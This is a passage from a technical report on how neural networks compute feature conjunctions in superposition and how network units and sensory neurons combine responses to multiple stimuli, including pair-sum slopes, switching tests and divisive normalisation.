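Interference here occurs when features happen to belong to the same subsets. It is always positive, and it is worst when one member of the pair is present with something else. The table shows typical values, but some triples of features will share many more units than expected. Hänni and colleagues prove that a width of order $\log^8 m/\varepsilon^2$ keeps every error below $\varepsilon$ for $m$ features, if the number of features active at once stays fixed. This width grows very slowly with $m$, but Shi and colleagues calculate that $\log_2^8 m$ alone is about 25 billion for a million features.

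If the inputs are themselves in superposition, the units receive imperfect readings of A and B, so interference also enters before the threshold. The required width rises to roughly $\sqrt{m}/\varepsilon^2$, ignoring logarithmic factors. A bad reading of A can affect the many conjunctions that involve A.

Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *The Ball and the Box*, isolate this second source of error by giving every pair its own readout unit. With $k$ active features in random directions, a pair's score is roughly the number of its members that are active (0, 1 or 2). The best threshold for detecting a pair is above the midpoint of 1.5, because pairs with one active member vastly outnumber pairs with two and so have more chances to produce an extreme error. When $\log k$ is negligible beside $\log m$, raising the threshold from 1.5 to its best value reduces the dimensions needed to get every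 pair right from about $8k\log m$ to $2k\log m$. The stored vector can stay narrow because the readout is large, with a separate unit for each of the $m(m-1)/2$ pairs.

### Why computing needs more width than storing

A network can store features in almost arbitrary directions, but to compute with them, its weights must specify which inputs belong to which output. Adler and Shavit (2024) use this difference to derive a lower bound in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*. They consider a network design that can compute any chosen list of $m'$ conjunctions, where only the weights determine the list.

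Even if the pairs are fixed, their outputs can come in $m'!$ different orders, and each order needs different weights. The weights must therefore hold at least $\log_2(m'!)$ bits, which is of order $m'\log m'$. A layer with $n$ inputs and $n$ outputs has $n^2$ weights. If the number of layers and the number of bits per weight are fixed, it follows that

$$n \ge c\sqrt{m'\log m'}$$

for some constant $c$. For a million conjunctions, $\log_2(m'!)$ is about 18.5 million bits. A single square matrix with 8 bits per weight would need 2.3 million weights, or about 1,520 units. Storage capacity can grow exponentially with width, but the number of features that a layer can compute in this sense grows no faster than $n^2/\log n$. A version of the bound also holds for networks that make errors on some inputs.

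Adler and Shavit come close to this limit with a network of order $\sqrt{m'}\log m'$ units, which is exact when at most two inputs are active. When inputs take part in few conjunctions, Adler and Shavit assign each conjunction a small random set of units, called an output channel, and send both of its inputs there. A bias of −1 removes the response to one input alone. The network then averages over the channel and encodes the result for the next layer. Inputs that take part in many conjunctions would fill too many channels, so they need a different arrangement. Allowing $v$ active inputs increases the width by a factor of order $v2^v\log m$.

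Shi and colleagues point out that the lower bound does not apply to every individual function. The network that computes all pairs from inputs in superposition has about $m^2/2$ outputs and a width near $\sqrt{m}$, well below $\sqrt{m'}$. There is only one "all pairs" task, so the network's weights don't have to encode which of many tasks to compute.

### Whether training finds such solutions

These constructions show that suitable weights exist, but the evidence that training finds them comes mainly from small networks. Shi and colleagues describe an early example from Elhage and colleagues' work on toy models, in which a network learned to use shared units to output the absolute values of sparse inputs. Where one feature wrongly excited another's output, a second unit inhibited that output, and a final ReLU removed any negative remainder.

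A more disputed example is compressed computation, a task that Braun and colleagues introduced in 2025. Their network of 50 ReLU units had to output the ReLU of each of 100 sparse inputs. Its error was lower than if it had computed 50 of the functions perfectly and ignored the rest, which suggested that it was computing more functions than it had units.

Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, found another explanation. The original network embedded its inputs in slightly overlapping directions and carried them past the units to the output. This was equivalent to training the 50 units on the target

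$$y = \mathrm{ReLU}(x) + Mx ,$$

where the matrix $M$ mixes a little of each input into the targets for the others. When the researchers removed $M$, so did the advantage on sparse inputs disappear. A network trained with the mixing returned to the error of the 50-function solution as soon as they continued its training on the clean target. The advantage also grew with the size of $M$, up to a point.

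Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Compressed Computation under $L^4$ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, removed the mixing and got a different result by minimising the fourth power of the error instead of its square. This could matter because the fourth power can favour sharing the error between outputs where the square favours sacrificing one of them. If one of two outputs has an error of 1 and the other has none, the mean is 0.5 under either measure. If both have an error of 0.8, the mean square is 0.64 but the mean fourth power is 0.41.

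The network trained on squared error learned half of the 100 functions and ignored the rest. The network trained on the fourth power of the error computed all 100 about equally well, and its loss was about 28 times lower than that of the 50-function solution. Each input activated a set of five to seven units, and each unit belonged to ten to twelve sets. When the researchers moved one input's activations onto another input's set of units, the decoder's strongest output changed to the second input in every case tested. This is good evidence that the sets identify the inputs. The outputs were systematically too small, because shrinking the active outputs also reduces the leakage into the many inactive ones.

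The three papers, all of which have Heimersheim as an author, report compatible results. The original advantage came from the mixing, but the same small network can compute in superposition when trained with another loss. Language models are trained with neither loss, so the experiments don't show how often language models compute in superposition. Shi and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Adler, Alistarh and Shavit that found output channels in small networks trained on conjunctions.

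Hänni and colleagues prove that a sufficiently wide layer with random weights makes every pairwise conjunction readable, so finding a readable conjunction in a larger model would not show that the model has learned to compute it. Researchers would also need to establish that later parts of the model depend on the conjunction.

### Can overlap encode a relation?

So far, this report has mostly treated overlap as a source of error. In *Feature Integration Spaces*, Claflin (2026) argues that some of it encodes how concepts combine. The motivating example is the word "surprise", which suggests joy when it occurs with "birthday" and anxiety with "diagnosis".

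Claflin's proposal concerns concepts that are present together, unlike the structural interference that Ivanov and colleagues describe. In their example of a hand game, rock, paper and scissors lie 120 degrees apart in a plane, which reflects the symmetry of the rules. A hand can show only one of them at a time, so their overlap is not evidence of a joint effect.

Overlap can produce the effect when combined with a threshold, but not alone, because in a sum "surprise" contributes the same amount of joy whatever accompanies it. Suppose "surprise" contributes 0.6 to the readings of both joy and anxiety, "birthday" contributes 0.6 to joy, and "diagnosis" contributes 0.6 to anxiety. If later units fire only above 1, "surprise" and "birthday" together activate the joy unit, at 1.2, but not the anxiety unit, at 0.6. "Surprise" and "diagnosis" together do the reverse. Output channels work the same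 way, in that two inputs overlap in a channel because the network needs to combine them.

A sceptic might say that the network just has another feature, "happy surprise", with its own direction. Both descriptions are correct in this example, because the overlap exists before the threshold and the conjunction feature exists after it. Adding a feature for a particular pair can also account for any nonadditive response to that pair, so nonadditivity alone cannot show which description is right.

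Claflin's own evidence is modest. Claflin trained a sparse autoencoder with 50,000 features on a middle layer of the language model OpenLLaMA-3B, then trained a second model to predict the remaining error from the active features, using both weighted sums and products of features. This reduced the error by 23 per cent, but 95.5 per cent of the correction came from the weighted sums rather than the products, where interactions between concepts should appear. The comparison also used only the autoencoder's 250 strongest features, which left an error of 0.367, whereas Claflin reports 0.136 for the autoencoder itself, so some of the improvement may have come from restoring what this limit removed.

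When Claflin trained the parts together, the weighted sums alone reduced the distortion of the language model's predictions by 50.9 per cent, and adding the products raised the reduction to 51.9 per cent. The behavioural test used formality and emotion, not surprise. Changing one learned combination feature altered the scores of formal and emotional words in a way that depended on both properties, with a p-value of 0.027. This result is less persuasive because Claflin had picked that feature from 7,500 for responding most strongly to the same conditions. Claflin accepts that a much larger autoencoder might learn some of the missing combinations as ordinary features.

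A better test uses combinations that the network has never seen. A general rule for combining concepts makes a prediction for a new pair, which a separate feature for each known pair cannot do. In *How can embedding models bind concepts?*, Uselis, Koishigarina and Oh (2026) trained transformers on scenes with two objects, then tested them on scenes in which both objects were new combinations of familiar concepts, such as colours and shapes. With 125,000 possible objects, accuracy rose from below chance to nearly perfect as the share seen in training increased from 30 to 40 per cent. Uselis and colleagues then tried to predict the models' vectors from the concepts in each scene. A sum of concept vectors predicted which concepts were present but failed to identify new objects. Adding products of concept vectors largely fixed this, and the models that generalised best also fitted the formula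 with products best.

CLIP, a widely used model that matches images with captions, behaved differently. A sum of concept vectors explained up to 84 per cent of the variance in its text vectors. After subtracting the concept vectors, Uselis and colleagues could decode individual concepts from text with only 6 per cent accuracy, down from 100 per cent, but they could still decode objects with 99 per cent accuracy. CLIP therefore represents objects by more than the sum of their concepts. Yet the product formula identified almost no new objects, and more flexible predictors never exceeded 20 per cent on its image vectors. These results fit a separate feature for each familiar conjunction better than they fit a reusable rule.

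The corresponding test for "surprise" would be to fit a rule to its effects with some words and use that rule to predict its effects with others. Claflin's experiments did not hold out combinations in this way, so a separate feature for each conjunction could explain their results equally well.

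## How responses to mixtures are measured

To find out how two concepts combine, researchers record the response to each alone and to both together. They then compare the combined response with a prediction from the separate ones, such as their sum or average. The same design works for monkey neurons, regions of the human brain and units in a network. An experiment produces hundreds or thousands of these comparisons, and some common ways of summarising them give the same value for very different kinds of combination.

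An object shown alone should have the same position, size and contrast as when it is shown in a pair. In *Multiple Object Response Normalization in Monkey Inferotemporal Cortex*, Zoccolan, Cox and DiCarlo (2005) set a pattern that later work on networks follows. They recorded from single neurons in the inferotemporal cortex, a late stage of visual processing, while monkeys looked at a fixed point. In one experiment, they showed a star, a cross and a triangle singly in each of three positions (9 conditions), in pairs (18) and all together (6). They showed the conditions in random order at five per second, repeating each 10 to 30 times.

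### Slopes, angles and patterns

Zoccolan and colleagues plotted each response to a pair against the sum of the responses to its members, and fitted the line

$$R_{AB} = p + m\,(R_A + R_B) .$$

The number $m$ is the pair-sum slope. If the intercept $p$ is zero, a slope of 1 means addition and a slope of 1/2 means averaging. With three objects, addition still gives 1, but averaging gives 1/3. Testing triples as well as pairs helps distinguish averaging from other sublinear rules. For example, the $1/\sqrt{k}$ shrinkage under RMSNorm would give slopes of 0.71 for pairs and 0.58 for triples.

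A slope summarises many points with one number. Tripp (2016), in *Similarities and differences between stimulus tuning in the inferotemporal visual cortex*, instead calculated an angle for each unit's response to each pair:

$$\theta = \arctan\frac{R_{AB}}{R_A + R_B} .$$

On the same plot, this is the angle between the horizontal axis and a line from the origin to the point. Addition gives 45 degrees and averaging about 27 degrees. A histogram of the angles shows whether most responses are near one of these values or widely scattered.

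Another measure uses the pattern of responses to an image across all the units. Researchers correlate the pattern for a pair with the mean of the patterns for its members. Mocz, Jeong and colleagues (2023), in *Multiple visual objects are represented differently in the human brain*, used both slopes and pattern correlations to compare human brain scans with vision networks.

### What a slope of 0.5 can hide

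The next table applies these measures to four units under five rules. Units 1 and 3 respond four times as strongly to A as to B, and units 2 and 4 do the opposite. The last five columns give each unit's response to the pair. Under the last rule, two units add their inputs and the other two do not respond.

| | A alone | B alone | Averaging | Addition | Maximum | A wins | Add or fall silent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
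| Unit 1 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| Unit 2 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Unit 3 | 1.6 | 0.4 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 0 |
| Unit 4 | 0.4 | 1.6 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 1.6 | 0.4 | 2.0 |
| Pair-sum slope | | | 0.5 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Angles | | | 27° | 45° | 39° | 39° or 11° | 45° or 0° |
| Correlation with mean pattern | | | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.47 | 0.30 |

Three of the rules give a slope of exactly 0.5, but individual units average only under the first. When A wins, the slope is 0.5 because the units that prefer A are as far above the averaging line as the others are below it. The angles distinguish the first rule from the last two rules, under which no angle is near 27 degrees.

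The correlation also separates averaging from the last two rules, but it can't separate averaging from addition, because it ignores overall scale and the sum of two patterns is twice their mean. A high correlation therefore shows that the two objects contribute about equally to the pattern, but not that each contribution has halved. The maximum rule also scores 1 here, though only because every unit responds four times as strongly to one object as to the other. Establishing averaging requires both a high pattern correlation and slopes near 0.5 in individual units.

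This problem arises in real networks. In the layers that Mocz and colleagues examined, only 5 to 35 per cent of units had slopes between 0.45 and 0.55, even where the slope for the whole layer was close to 0.5. They calculated the layer's slope by averaging each unit's responses over all the pairs and then fitting one line across units. Averaging over pairs can hide competition between objects. If one object alone determines the response to each pair, and each object does so equally often, a unit's mean response to pairs equals its mean response to single objects, and the slope is 0.5.

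Fitting one line across many neurons can also exaggerate how well a rule works. A neuron that fires strongly at everything has high values on both axes, and a quiet neuron has low values on both, so the points follow a line even if the rule doesn't hold for individual neurons. In the data of Zoccolan and colleagues, the correlation between responses to pairs and the summed single responses was 0.92. When they divided each neuron's responses by its largest response, the correlation fell to 0.58 and the slope fell from 0.55 to 0.44.

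A slope of 0.5 is also trivial if a unit responds identically to every image, because its response to the pair is then necessarily half the sum of its responses to A and B. Untrained networks can come close to this, so the slope is meaningful only if the units respond differently to different objects.

### Choosing pairs that separate the rules

If A and B were equally effective in every pair, a unit that always took the maximum would have a slope of 0.5, just like an averaging unit, because the average and maximum of two equal responses are the same. Zoccolan and colleagues found that the maximum rule's predictions had a correlation of 0.91 with the responses to pairs, almost the same as for averaging.

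To distinguish the two rules, they divided all three responses by the larger of the two single-object responses. The stronger object then has a response of 1 and the weaker one a response of $r$, between 0 and 1. Averaging predicts $(1+r)/2$ for the pair, and the maximum rule always predicts 1. When $r$ is 0.9, the predictions are 0.95 and 1, too close to distinguish in noisy data. When $r$ is 0.2, they are 0.6 and 1. For pairs in which the weaker object's response was less than half the stronger one's, averaging predicted a typical value of 0.68, and the measured median across neurons was 0.7. The disadvantage of this method is that noise in the divisor scatters the points.

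A different problem arises if every pair combines the object that evokes a neuron's strongest response with an ineffective one. The sum on the horizontal axis then hardly varies, which makes it hard to estimate the slope. Zoccolan and colleagues suggest that this is why a 1999 study by Missal and colleagues found no correlation between responses to pairs and the summed responses. A good set of pairs therefore ranges from equally effective objects to very unequal ones.

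### Weighted averages

Averaging gives both objects equal weight, but one may contribute more to the response. To test this, Mocz and colleagues predicted each pair's pattern with the same kind of weighted average as Bao and Tsao. They raised $w$ from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1 and looked for the weight that gave the highest correlation between predicted and measured patterns.

Combining results from many pairs can mislead here too. Suppose the patterns for the two objects are uncorrelated and vary by the same amount, and the response to the pair matches the upper object's pattern in half of the pairs and the lower object's in the rest. The correlation averaged over all pairs is then highest at $w = 0.5$, even though no single response is a mixture. This peak is only 0.71, whereas true averaging would reach 1 without noise. Both the height and the position of the peak matter, and fitting a separate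 weight to each pair would avoid the problem.

A close fit doesn't identify the operation that produced the response. *The normalization model predicts responses in the human visual cortex* points out that several earlier studies had fitted weighted averages to responses in the monkey brain without testing divisive normalisation directly. Softmax attention also produces a weighted average, but calculates it differently.

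### Correcting for noise

A network normally produces the same activations each time it receives the same image, but a brain's measured responses vary, so even a perfect rule can't predict them exactly.

For the brain scans, Mocz and colleagues split the data into odd and even runs. They correlated a pair's pattern in one half with the mean pattern of its members in the other half, then divided the result by the correlation between the pair's own patterns in the two halves. For example, if the first correlation is 0.57 and the second is 0.60, the corrected value is 0.95. To test for averaging, they checked whether this value fell below 1.

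This correction can overstate how well averaging predicts the response to a pair. Taking the mean of two single-object patterns also averages their noise, so the mean is less noisy than one measurement of the pair. If the signal and the noise in the pair's pattern have equal variance and all the noise is independent, its two halves correlate at 0.50. Under perfect averaging, the pair's pattern would correlate with the mean pattern at 0.58, for a corrected value of about 1.15. The corrected value could therefore be 1 even when the response departs from averaging.

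For single neurons, Zoccolan and colleagues instead estimated how much of the variance came from noise, using repeated presentations of the same image. They subtracted this amount from both the variance to be explained and the variance that the rule left unexplained:

$$\text{share explained} = 1 - \frac{\text{unexplained variance} - \text{noise}}{\text{total variance} - \text{noise}} .$$

Suppose a neuron's mean responses to different pairs have a variance of 30, and averaging leaves 18 of that unexplained. Averaging then explains 12 of the 30, or 40 per cent. If noise accounts for 9 of the 30, only 21 could be explained, so the corrected share is 12 of 21, or 57 per cent. The method needs neurons whose responses differ reliably between objects, and only 34 of the 79 responsive neurons met that standard.

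### Averaging, or switching between trials

A neuron may respond to a pair as if only A were present on half of the trials and only B on the rest. Its mean response is then halfway between its responses to A and to B, just as it would be if the neuron averaged the two on every trial. Caruso, Mohl and colleagues (2018), in *Single neurons may encode simultaneous stimuli by switching between activity patterns*, introduced a test for this switching that uses the number of spikes (electrical pulses) the neuron fires on each trial.

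The test assumes that spike counts follow a Poisson distribution, in which the variance equals the mean. It sorts the response to a pair into one of four categories. The examples below are for a neuron that averages 20 spikes per trial for A and 50 for B.

| Category | Response to A and B together | Mean count | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single | Like the response to the same one object on every trial | 20 or 50 | 20 or 50 |
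| Intermediate | Between the two single responses on every trial | 35 for averaging | 35 |
| Outside | Above both single responses, or below both | 70 for addition | 70 |
| Mixture | Like A on some trials and like B on others | 35 for equal shares | 260 |

The spread of the spike counts separates an averaging neuron from one that switches, but the mean doesn't, because it is 35 for both. The averaging neuron's counts cluster around 35, whereas the switching neuron's form two groups, around 20 and 50. Switching adds $15^2 = 225$ to the ordinary variance of 35, because each group's mean is 15 spikes from the overall mean.

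The test starts by giving the four categories equal probability, then calculates from the counts how probable each one is. Mohl, Caruso and colleagues (2020), in *Sensitivity and specificity of a Bayesian single trial analysis*, checked it on simulated neurons that fired at these same rates, in spikes per second, during one-second trials. With 20 trials per condition, it correctly identified all 100 mixtures, 99 of 100 intermediates, 97 of 100 outsides and 90 of 100 singles. It needed more trials when the responses to A and B were closer together. For neurons that fired fewer than 15 times a second even in response to their preferred object, it barely reached 95 per cent accuracy with 50 trials per condition.

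Shorter recordings also make switching harder to detect. In a 0.1-second window, the same switching neuron would have a mean count of 3.5 and a variance of 5.75, so the ratio of variance to mean would fall from 7.4 to 1.6. Zoccolan and colleagues used such a window to check whether shifts of attention between the two objects could explain their results. Switching would have produced an average ratio of 1.24 for their neurons, but they measured 1.05, close to the Poisson value of 1.

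The categories are broad, and some responses are misclassified. In *Multiple objects evoke fluctuating responses in several regions of the visual pathway*, Schmehl, Caruso and colleagues (2024) note that a neuron that switches in the middle of a trial will tend to look "intermediate", and one that responds to A on 90 per cent of trials will probably look "single". The "outside" category includes both addition and strong suppression. Winner-take-all and maximum responses can both be classed as "single", and telling them apart requires a second neuron with the opposite preference, as with units P and Q.

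The Poisson assumption also matters because a wide spread of counts for the pair is weaker evidence of switching if the neuron's responses to A alone already vary more than a Poisson distribution allows. Schmehl and colleagues excluded cases in which the variance of the single-object responses averaged more than three times the mean. *Spike count analysis for multiplexing inference (SCAMPI)* (Chen, Groh and Tokdar, 2026) presents an enhanced version of the test that still uses mixtures of Poisson distributions. *Generalizing SCAMPI* (2026) relaxes the assumption by letting the responses to each single object have several firing levels. It also distinguishes fixed responses from slow and fast switching.

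Brain scans have a similar ambiguity across space, because each voxel, the smallest volume a scan measures, contains millions of neurons. If half of them responded to a pair as if only A were present, and the other half as if only B were, the voxel's response could exactly equal the average of its responses to A and B alone, even though no single neuron averaged the two.

### Choices that change the result

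Researchers must first choose which units to include. A unit that receives input only from A's position responds to the pair exactly as it does to A alone, so it appears to add its responses to the two objects. To avoid this, Jacob, Pramod and colleagues (2021), in *Qualitative similarities and differences in visual object representations*, kept only network units whose activation varied between objects at every position. In the network VGG-16, this excluded every unit before the 23rd layer.

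Choosing units by their strongest responses can also bias the result. Tripp plotted the 100 units with the largest responses to pairs, which could favour units with unusually strong pair responses. He found a similar pattern in a random selection, with more points near zero. In noisy data, the opposite bias arises if researchers choose A because it produced a neuron's largest response, then use that same measurement as the response to A alone. The measurement is probably too high, so the response to the pair looks more sublinear than it is. Zoccolan and colleagues avoided this in their second experiment by choosing each neuron's preferred object in a separate round of tests.

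Researchers must also choose what baseline to subtract. Without subtraction, a neuron's resting rate, like a unit's bias, counts twice in the sum of the single responses but only once in the response to the pair. If a neuron fires 5 times a second with nothing on the screen, and A and B each add exactly 1, the raw rates are 6 for A, 6 for B and 7 for the pair. The response to the pair is then 0.58 of the sum, close to the 0.5 that averaging would give, even though the two effects simply add. In the recordings of Zoccolan and colleagues, the ratio was already about 0.5 before the neurons had begun to respond to the images. This error can distort ratios and angles, but not a slope fitted with an intercept, because a constant baseline changes only the intercept.

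A network's baseline comes from an empty image, and the colour of that image can affect the result. Mocz and colleagues tested objects on grey and white backgrounds, and for 3 of the 15 layers the choice of background changed whether the slope differed significantly from the human one.

The positions of the objects matter. If B covers part of A, the response to A may fall simply because less of A is visible. Even when both are visible, two overlapping patterns can look like a single new object. In one visual area, Schmehl and colleagues classified about 45 per cent of responses as mixtures when two patterns were side by side, but only 1.4 per cent when two gratings overlapped to form a plaid. Mocz and colleagues cite evidence that simple averaging fails when two objects are connected or belong together, like a water jug and a cup. Results from pairs of unrelated objects may therefore not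 apply to ordinary scenes.

Adding an object usually also adds contrast and total image energy, so a stronger response to a pair doesn't show that a unit is responding to both objects rather than to the added contrast or energy. One useful control is to show two copies of the same object, as Zoccolan and colleagues did with each neuron's preferred object. If the object is equally effective in both positions, averaging predicts the same response as to a single copy, and addition predicts twice that response. The relative contrast of the objects also affects the response, as it did in the cells Bao and Tsao recorded.

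Experimenters can also create averaging by the way they combine two images. If they average two photographs pixel by pixel, each object has half its original contrast. A linear network would then respond with the average of its responses to the two photographs, even with no competition between the objects. If they instead placed both objects at full contrast in separate parts of one image, the same network's response would be the sum of its responses to each object alone, after the response to the background is subtracted from all three.

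## Normalisation and averaging in biological sensory systems

In many sensory systems, a neuron's response to two stimuli together is smaller than the sum of its responses to each alone. In the early 1990s, David Heeger proposed divisive normalisation to explain nonlinear responses in the visual cortex of cats, and neuroscientists have since applied it to much of the brain. The normalisation equation can produce addition, averaging or winner-take-all responses, depending on how strong the stimuli are and which other neurons respond to them.

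### From addition to averaging in one equation

In the form that Lian and Burkitt use, the response of neuron $j$ is

$$R_j = \gamma\,\frac{D_j^{\,n}}{\sigma^n + \sum_k D_k^{\,n}} .$$

The driving input $D_j$ is a weighted sum of the neuron's sensory inputs, and the weights determine which stimuli the neuron prefers. The sum in the denominator combines the driving inputs of many neurons, called the normalisation pool, which usually includes neuron $j$ itself. The constant $\sigma$ prevents division by zero and sets how active the pool must be before it has much effect. The exponent $n$ amplifies strong inputs more than weak ones. In the primary visual cortex (V1), $n$ is usually between 1 and 3.5, with an average of about 2. The factor $\gamma$ scales the whole response.

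Suppose that $n$ and $\gamma$ are both 1. Stimulus A drives a neuron by 10 and stimulus B drives it by 2, and each stimulus adds 10 to the pool. If the constant in the denominator is 1, the response to A alone is 10/(1 + 10) = 0.91, and the response to A and B together is 12/(1 + 20) = 0.57.

| Constant | A alone | B alone | A and B | Average of the two | Sum of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
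| 1 | 0.91 | 0.18 | 0.57 | 0.55 | 1.09 |
| 40 | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.24 |
| 100 | 0.091 | 0.018 | 0.100 | 0.055 | 0.109 |

As in the vision networks with built-in normalisation, the response to the pair is a fraction of the sum, and that fraction depends on the constant. Here it is $(\sigma+10)/(\sigma+20)$. Only the constant's size relative to the pool matters, so keeping the constant at 1 and making both stimuli a hundred times weaker would give exactly the responses in the bottom row. The equation therefore gives addition for weak stimuli and averaging for strong ones. RMSNorm has essentially no constant, so features compete under it however weak they are.

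B alone excites the neuron, but whether it raises or lowers the response to A depends on the constant. B adds 2 to the numerator and 10 to the denominator, so it pulls the response towards 2/10, or 0.2. With a constant of 1, the response to A is above 0.2 and B suppresses it. With a constant of 40, the response is already 0.2 and B has no effect. With a constant of 100, the response is below 0.2 and B raises it slightly.

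### Overlapping gratings in primary visual cortex

Neurons in V1 respond most strongly to edges at particular orientations, and experimenters often test them with gratings, which are patterns of parallel stripes. A horizontal grating may produce no response in a neuron tuned to vertical edges, yet reduce its response to a vertical grating when the two overlap. This effect is called cross-orientation suppression. In the normalisation model, it occurs because the horizontal grating adds to the pool that divides the neuron's drive, but not to the drive itself.

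The next table shows the responses of two neurons, one driven only by the vertical grating and the other only by the horizontal one. The exponent is 2, the constant is equivalent to 10 per cent contrast, and each neuron's driving input is the contrast of its grating.

| Vertical contrast | Horizontal contrast | Vertical neuron | Horizontal neuron |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0.96 | 0 |
| 0 | 10% | 0 | 0.50 |
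| 50% | 50% | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| 50% | 10% | 0.93 | 0.04 |

When two gratings of equal contrast are shown together, each V1 neuron's response is close to the average of its responses to the two gratings alone. When the contrasts are unequal, the higher-contrast grating determines the response almost completely, even though the other grating produces a good response on its own. Bao and Tsao cite V1 recordings that show this shift from averaging to winner-take-all as the contrasts diverge.

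*Learning divisive normalization in primary visual cortex* (Burg, Cadena and colleagues, 2021) fitted a normalisation model to the responses of 166 V1 neurons in two monkeys. The monkeys viewed natural images and textures instead of gratings, which are convenient but artificial. The model learned the neurons' preferred features and the weights in the normalisation pool from the data. It explained 49.6 per cent of the variance that any model could explain, compared with 46.6 per cent for the same model without normalisation. A three-layer convolutional network explained 52.3 per cent.

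In the pool that the model learned, features with similar orientations suppressed each other most, whereas in the textbook version nearby neurons of every orientation contribute equally. The model with this selective pool closed 52 per cent of the gap between the simplest model and the three-layer network, compared with 41 per cent for a model with an unselective pool. The three-layer network also developed cross-orientation suppression without built-in division, so finding this suppression doesn't establish that a network or brain contains a divisive step.

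### Mixed neighbours and specialised patches

The standard result for the inferotemporal cortex is the pair-sum slope of about 0.55 that Zoccolan and colleagues measured in monkeys. The equation gives this slope when the exponent is 1, the two objects add equally to the pool, and the constant is about 22 per cent of what one object adds. DiCarlo's lecture slides on MIT OpenCourseWare state that averaging explains about 63 per cent of the variance in individual neurons' responses. Averaging fit almost perfectly when the researchers pooled neurons. In a second experiment, they varied the shapes of cars, faces and abstract silhouettes in small steps. The response to a pair depended mainly on how well each object drove the neuron alone, not on what the objects were.

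Jacob and colleagues treat averaging as the typical behaviour of neurons in high-level visual areas, but Bao and Tsao found that whether neurons average depends on where one records. Bao and Tsao used brain scans of three monkeys to locate a patch of cortex where most neurons prefer faces, and recorded their face-selective cells there. Below, "contralateral" means on the side of the visual field opposite the recorded hemisphere, and "ipsilateral" means on the same side.

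| Pair | Result | Measurement |
|---|---|---|
| Contralateral face, ipsilateral object | Face wins | Face weight 0.84 to 0.96 |
| Ipsilateral face, contralateral object | Weighted average | Face weight 0.21 to 0.78 |
| Face and object, one above the other | Face mostly wins | Face weight 0.68 to 1.08 |
| Two faces side by side | Contralateral face wins | Tuning kept: 0.96 and −0.03 |
| Two faces, one above the other | Averaging | Tuning kept: 0.45 and 0.58 |

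The face weights are medians across cells at five levels of relative contrast. A weight slightly above 1 means the pair produced a slightly stronger response than the face alone. For two faces, the figures compare how strongly the cell's response varied with each face's features when that face was in the pair and when it was alone. The cells responded selectively to the ipsilateral face when it was alone, but lost almost all sensitivity to it when another face was present.

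Bao and Tsao explain all five results with one equation:

$$R = \frac{A w_1 c_1 + B w_2 c_2}{w_1 c_1 + w_2 c_2 + \sigma} .$$

$A$ and $B$ are the cell's responses to each object alone at high contrast, $c_1$ and $c_2$ are the contrasts, and $w_1$ and $w_2$ measure how strongly each object activates the cell's neighbours. If $\sigma$ is small, the cell's response to both objects together is a weighted average of $A$ and $B$, in which the first object's share is $w_1c_1/(w_1c_1+w_2c_2)$. In a face patch, a face might activate the neighbours nine times as strongly as a shoe does, so its share at equal contrast would be 0.9. Two faces that activate the neighbours equally would each have a share of 0.5.

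To test this, they independently estimated the pool using the local field potential, an electrical signal that reflects the combined activity of thousands of nearby neurons. With these estimates as weights, the model's predictions correlated with the measured responses at 0.994 for horizontal pairs and 0.987 for vertical pairs. A cell's own preference isn't enough to predict how it combines objects. In the face patch, 25 cells responded more to a contralateral object than to an ipsilateral face but still averaged the two, whereas cells in a patch specialised for bodies responded to a contralateral body as if an ipsilateral face were absent.

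This may reconcile the two sets of results. Zoccolan and colleagues sampled cells across a wide area, where neighbouring cells probably had mixed preferences, so the objects would add similar amounts to the pool. In Bao and Tsao's simulations, a classifier recognised objects in clutter better under winner-take-all than under averaging. But winner-take-all also makes the losing object hard or impossible to read from the same patch. Another patch, or the corresponding patch in the other hemisphere, may still represent it.

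### Attention changes the weights

In an influential extension of the model, attention multiplies the driving inputs from the attended stimulus before the division. This increases the stimulus's drive and its contribution to the pool. In the first example, with a constant of 1, tripling A's inputs raises the response to the pair from 0.57 to 32/41, or 0.78. Tripling B's inputs instead lowers the response to 16/41, or 0.39. Attention to the less effective stimulus can therefore reduce a neuron's response, even though attention only amplifies inputs.

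The extension also accounts for an apparent conflict between experiments. In some, attention acted like an increase in contrast and had little effect on a response that had already saturated. In others, it raised the response even at full contrast. The first result occurs when attention covers the whole pool, because it then multiplies the neuron's drive and the pool alike. The second occurs when the stimulus is large and attention is narrow, because attention then boosts the neuron's drive but only part of the pool.

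*The normalization model predicts responses in the human visual cortex* used brain scans of 19 people as they viewed semi-transparent pictures of bodies and houses, alone or superimposed. They attended either to one kind of picture or to the colour of a central dot. Superimposing the pictures made it hard to select one by its position. The researchers fitted a normalisation model, a weighted sum and a weighted average to half of the data and used them to predict the other half. Normalisation predicted the responses best in all five visual regions. When people ignored both pictures, its predictions were closer to plain averaging.

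The result of this comparison is better evidence that the two pictures compete than that division is the cause. The "weighted average" used in the comparison multiplies the response to the attended picture by a factor, adds the response to the other picture and halves the total, so a larger weight for one picture doesn't reduce the other's. In Bao and Tsao's formula the weights sum to 1, and normalisation reduces to that formula when the constant is small.

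### Taking turns

Mohl and colleagues report that some neurons switch between their two single-stimulus responses instead of averaging them, and suggest that this could let one population represent several stimuli in turn. When units P and Q from the first section both average, their activations are (0.6, 0.6). If they switch together, the pair alternates between (1.0, 0.2) and (0.2, 1.0), so each object is represented at full strength part of the time. If they switch independently, they sometimes give (1.0, 1.0) or (0.2, 0.2), which match neither object.

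Schmehl and colleagues rarely found switching in their recordings when gratings overlapped, so it probably doesn't explain cross-orientation suppression. Partial switching is harder to rule out. Mohl and colleagues simulated neurons whose firing rates on each trial were close, but not equal, to one of the single-stimulus rates. Their test identified switching at 90 per cent similarity, but at 80 per cent it classified many neurons as averaging. Switching is also compatible with normalisation. If the weights on the two stimuli alternated from trial to trial, perhaps because attention moved between them, a neuron that follows the normalisation equation would switch.

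### Smell and combined senses

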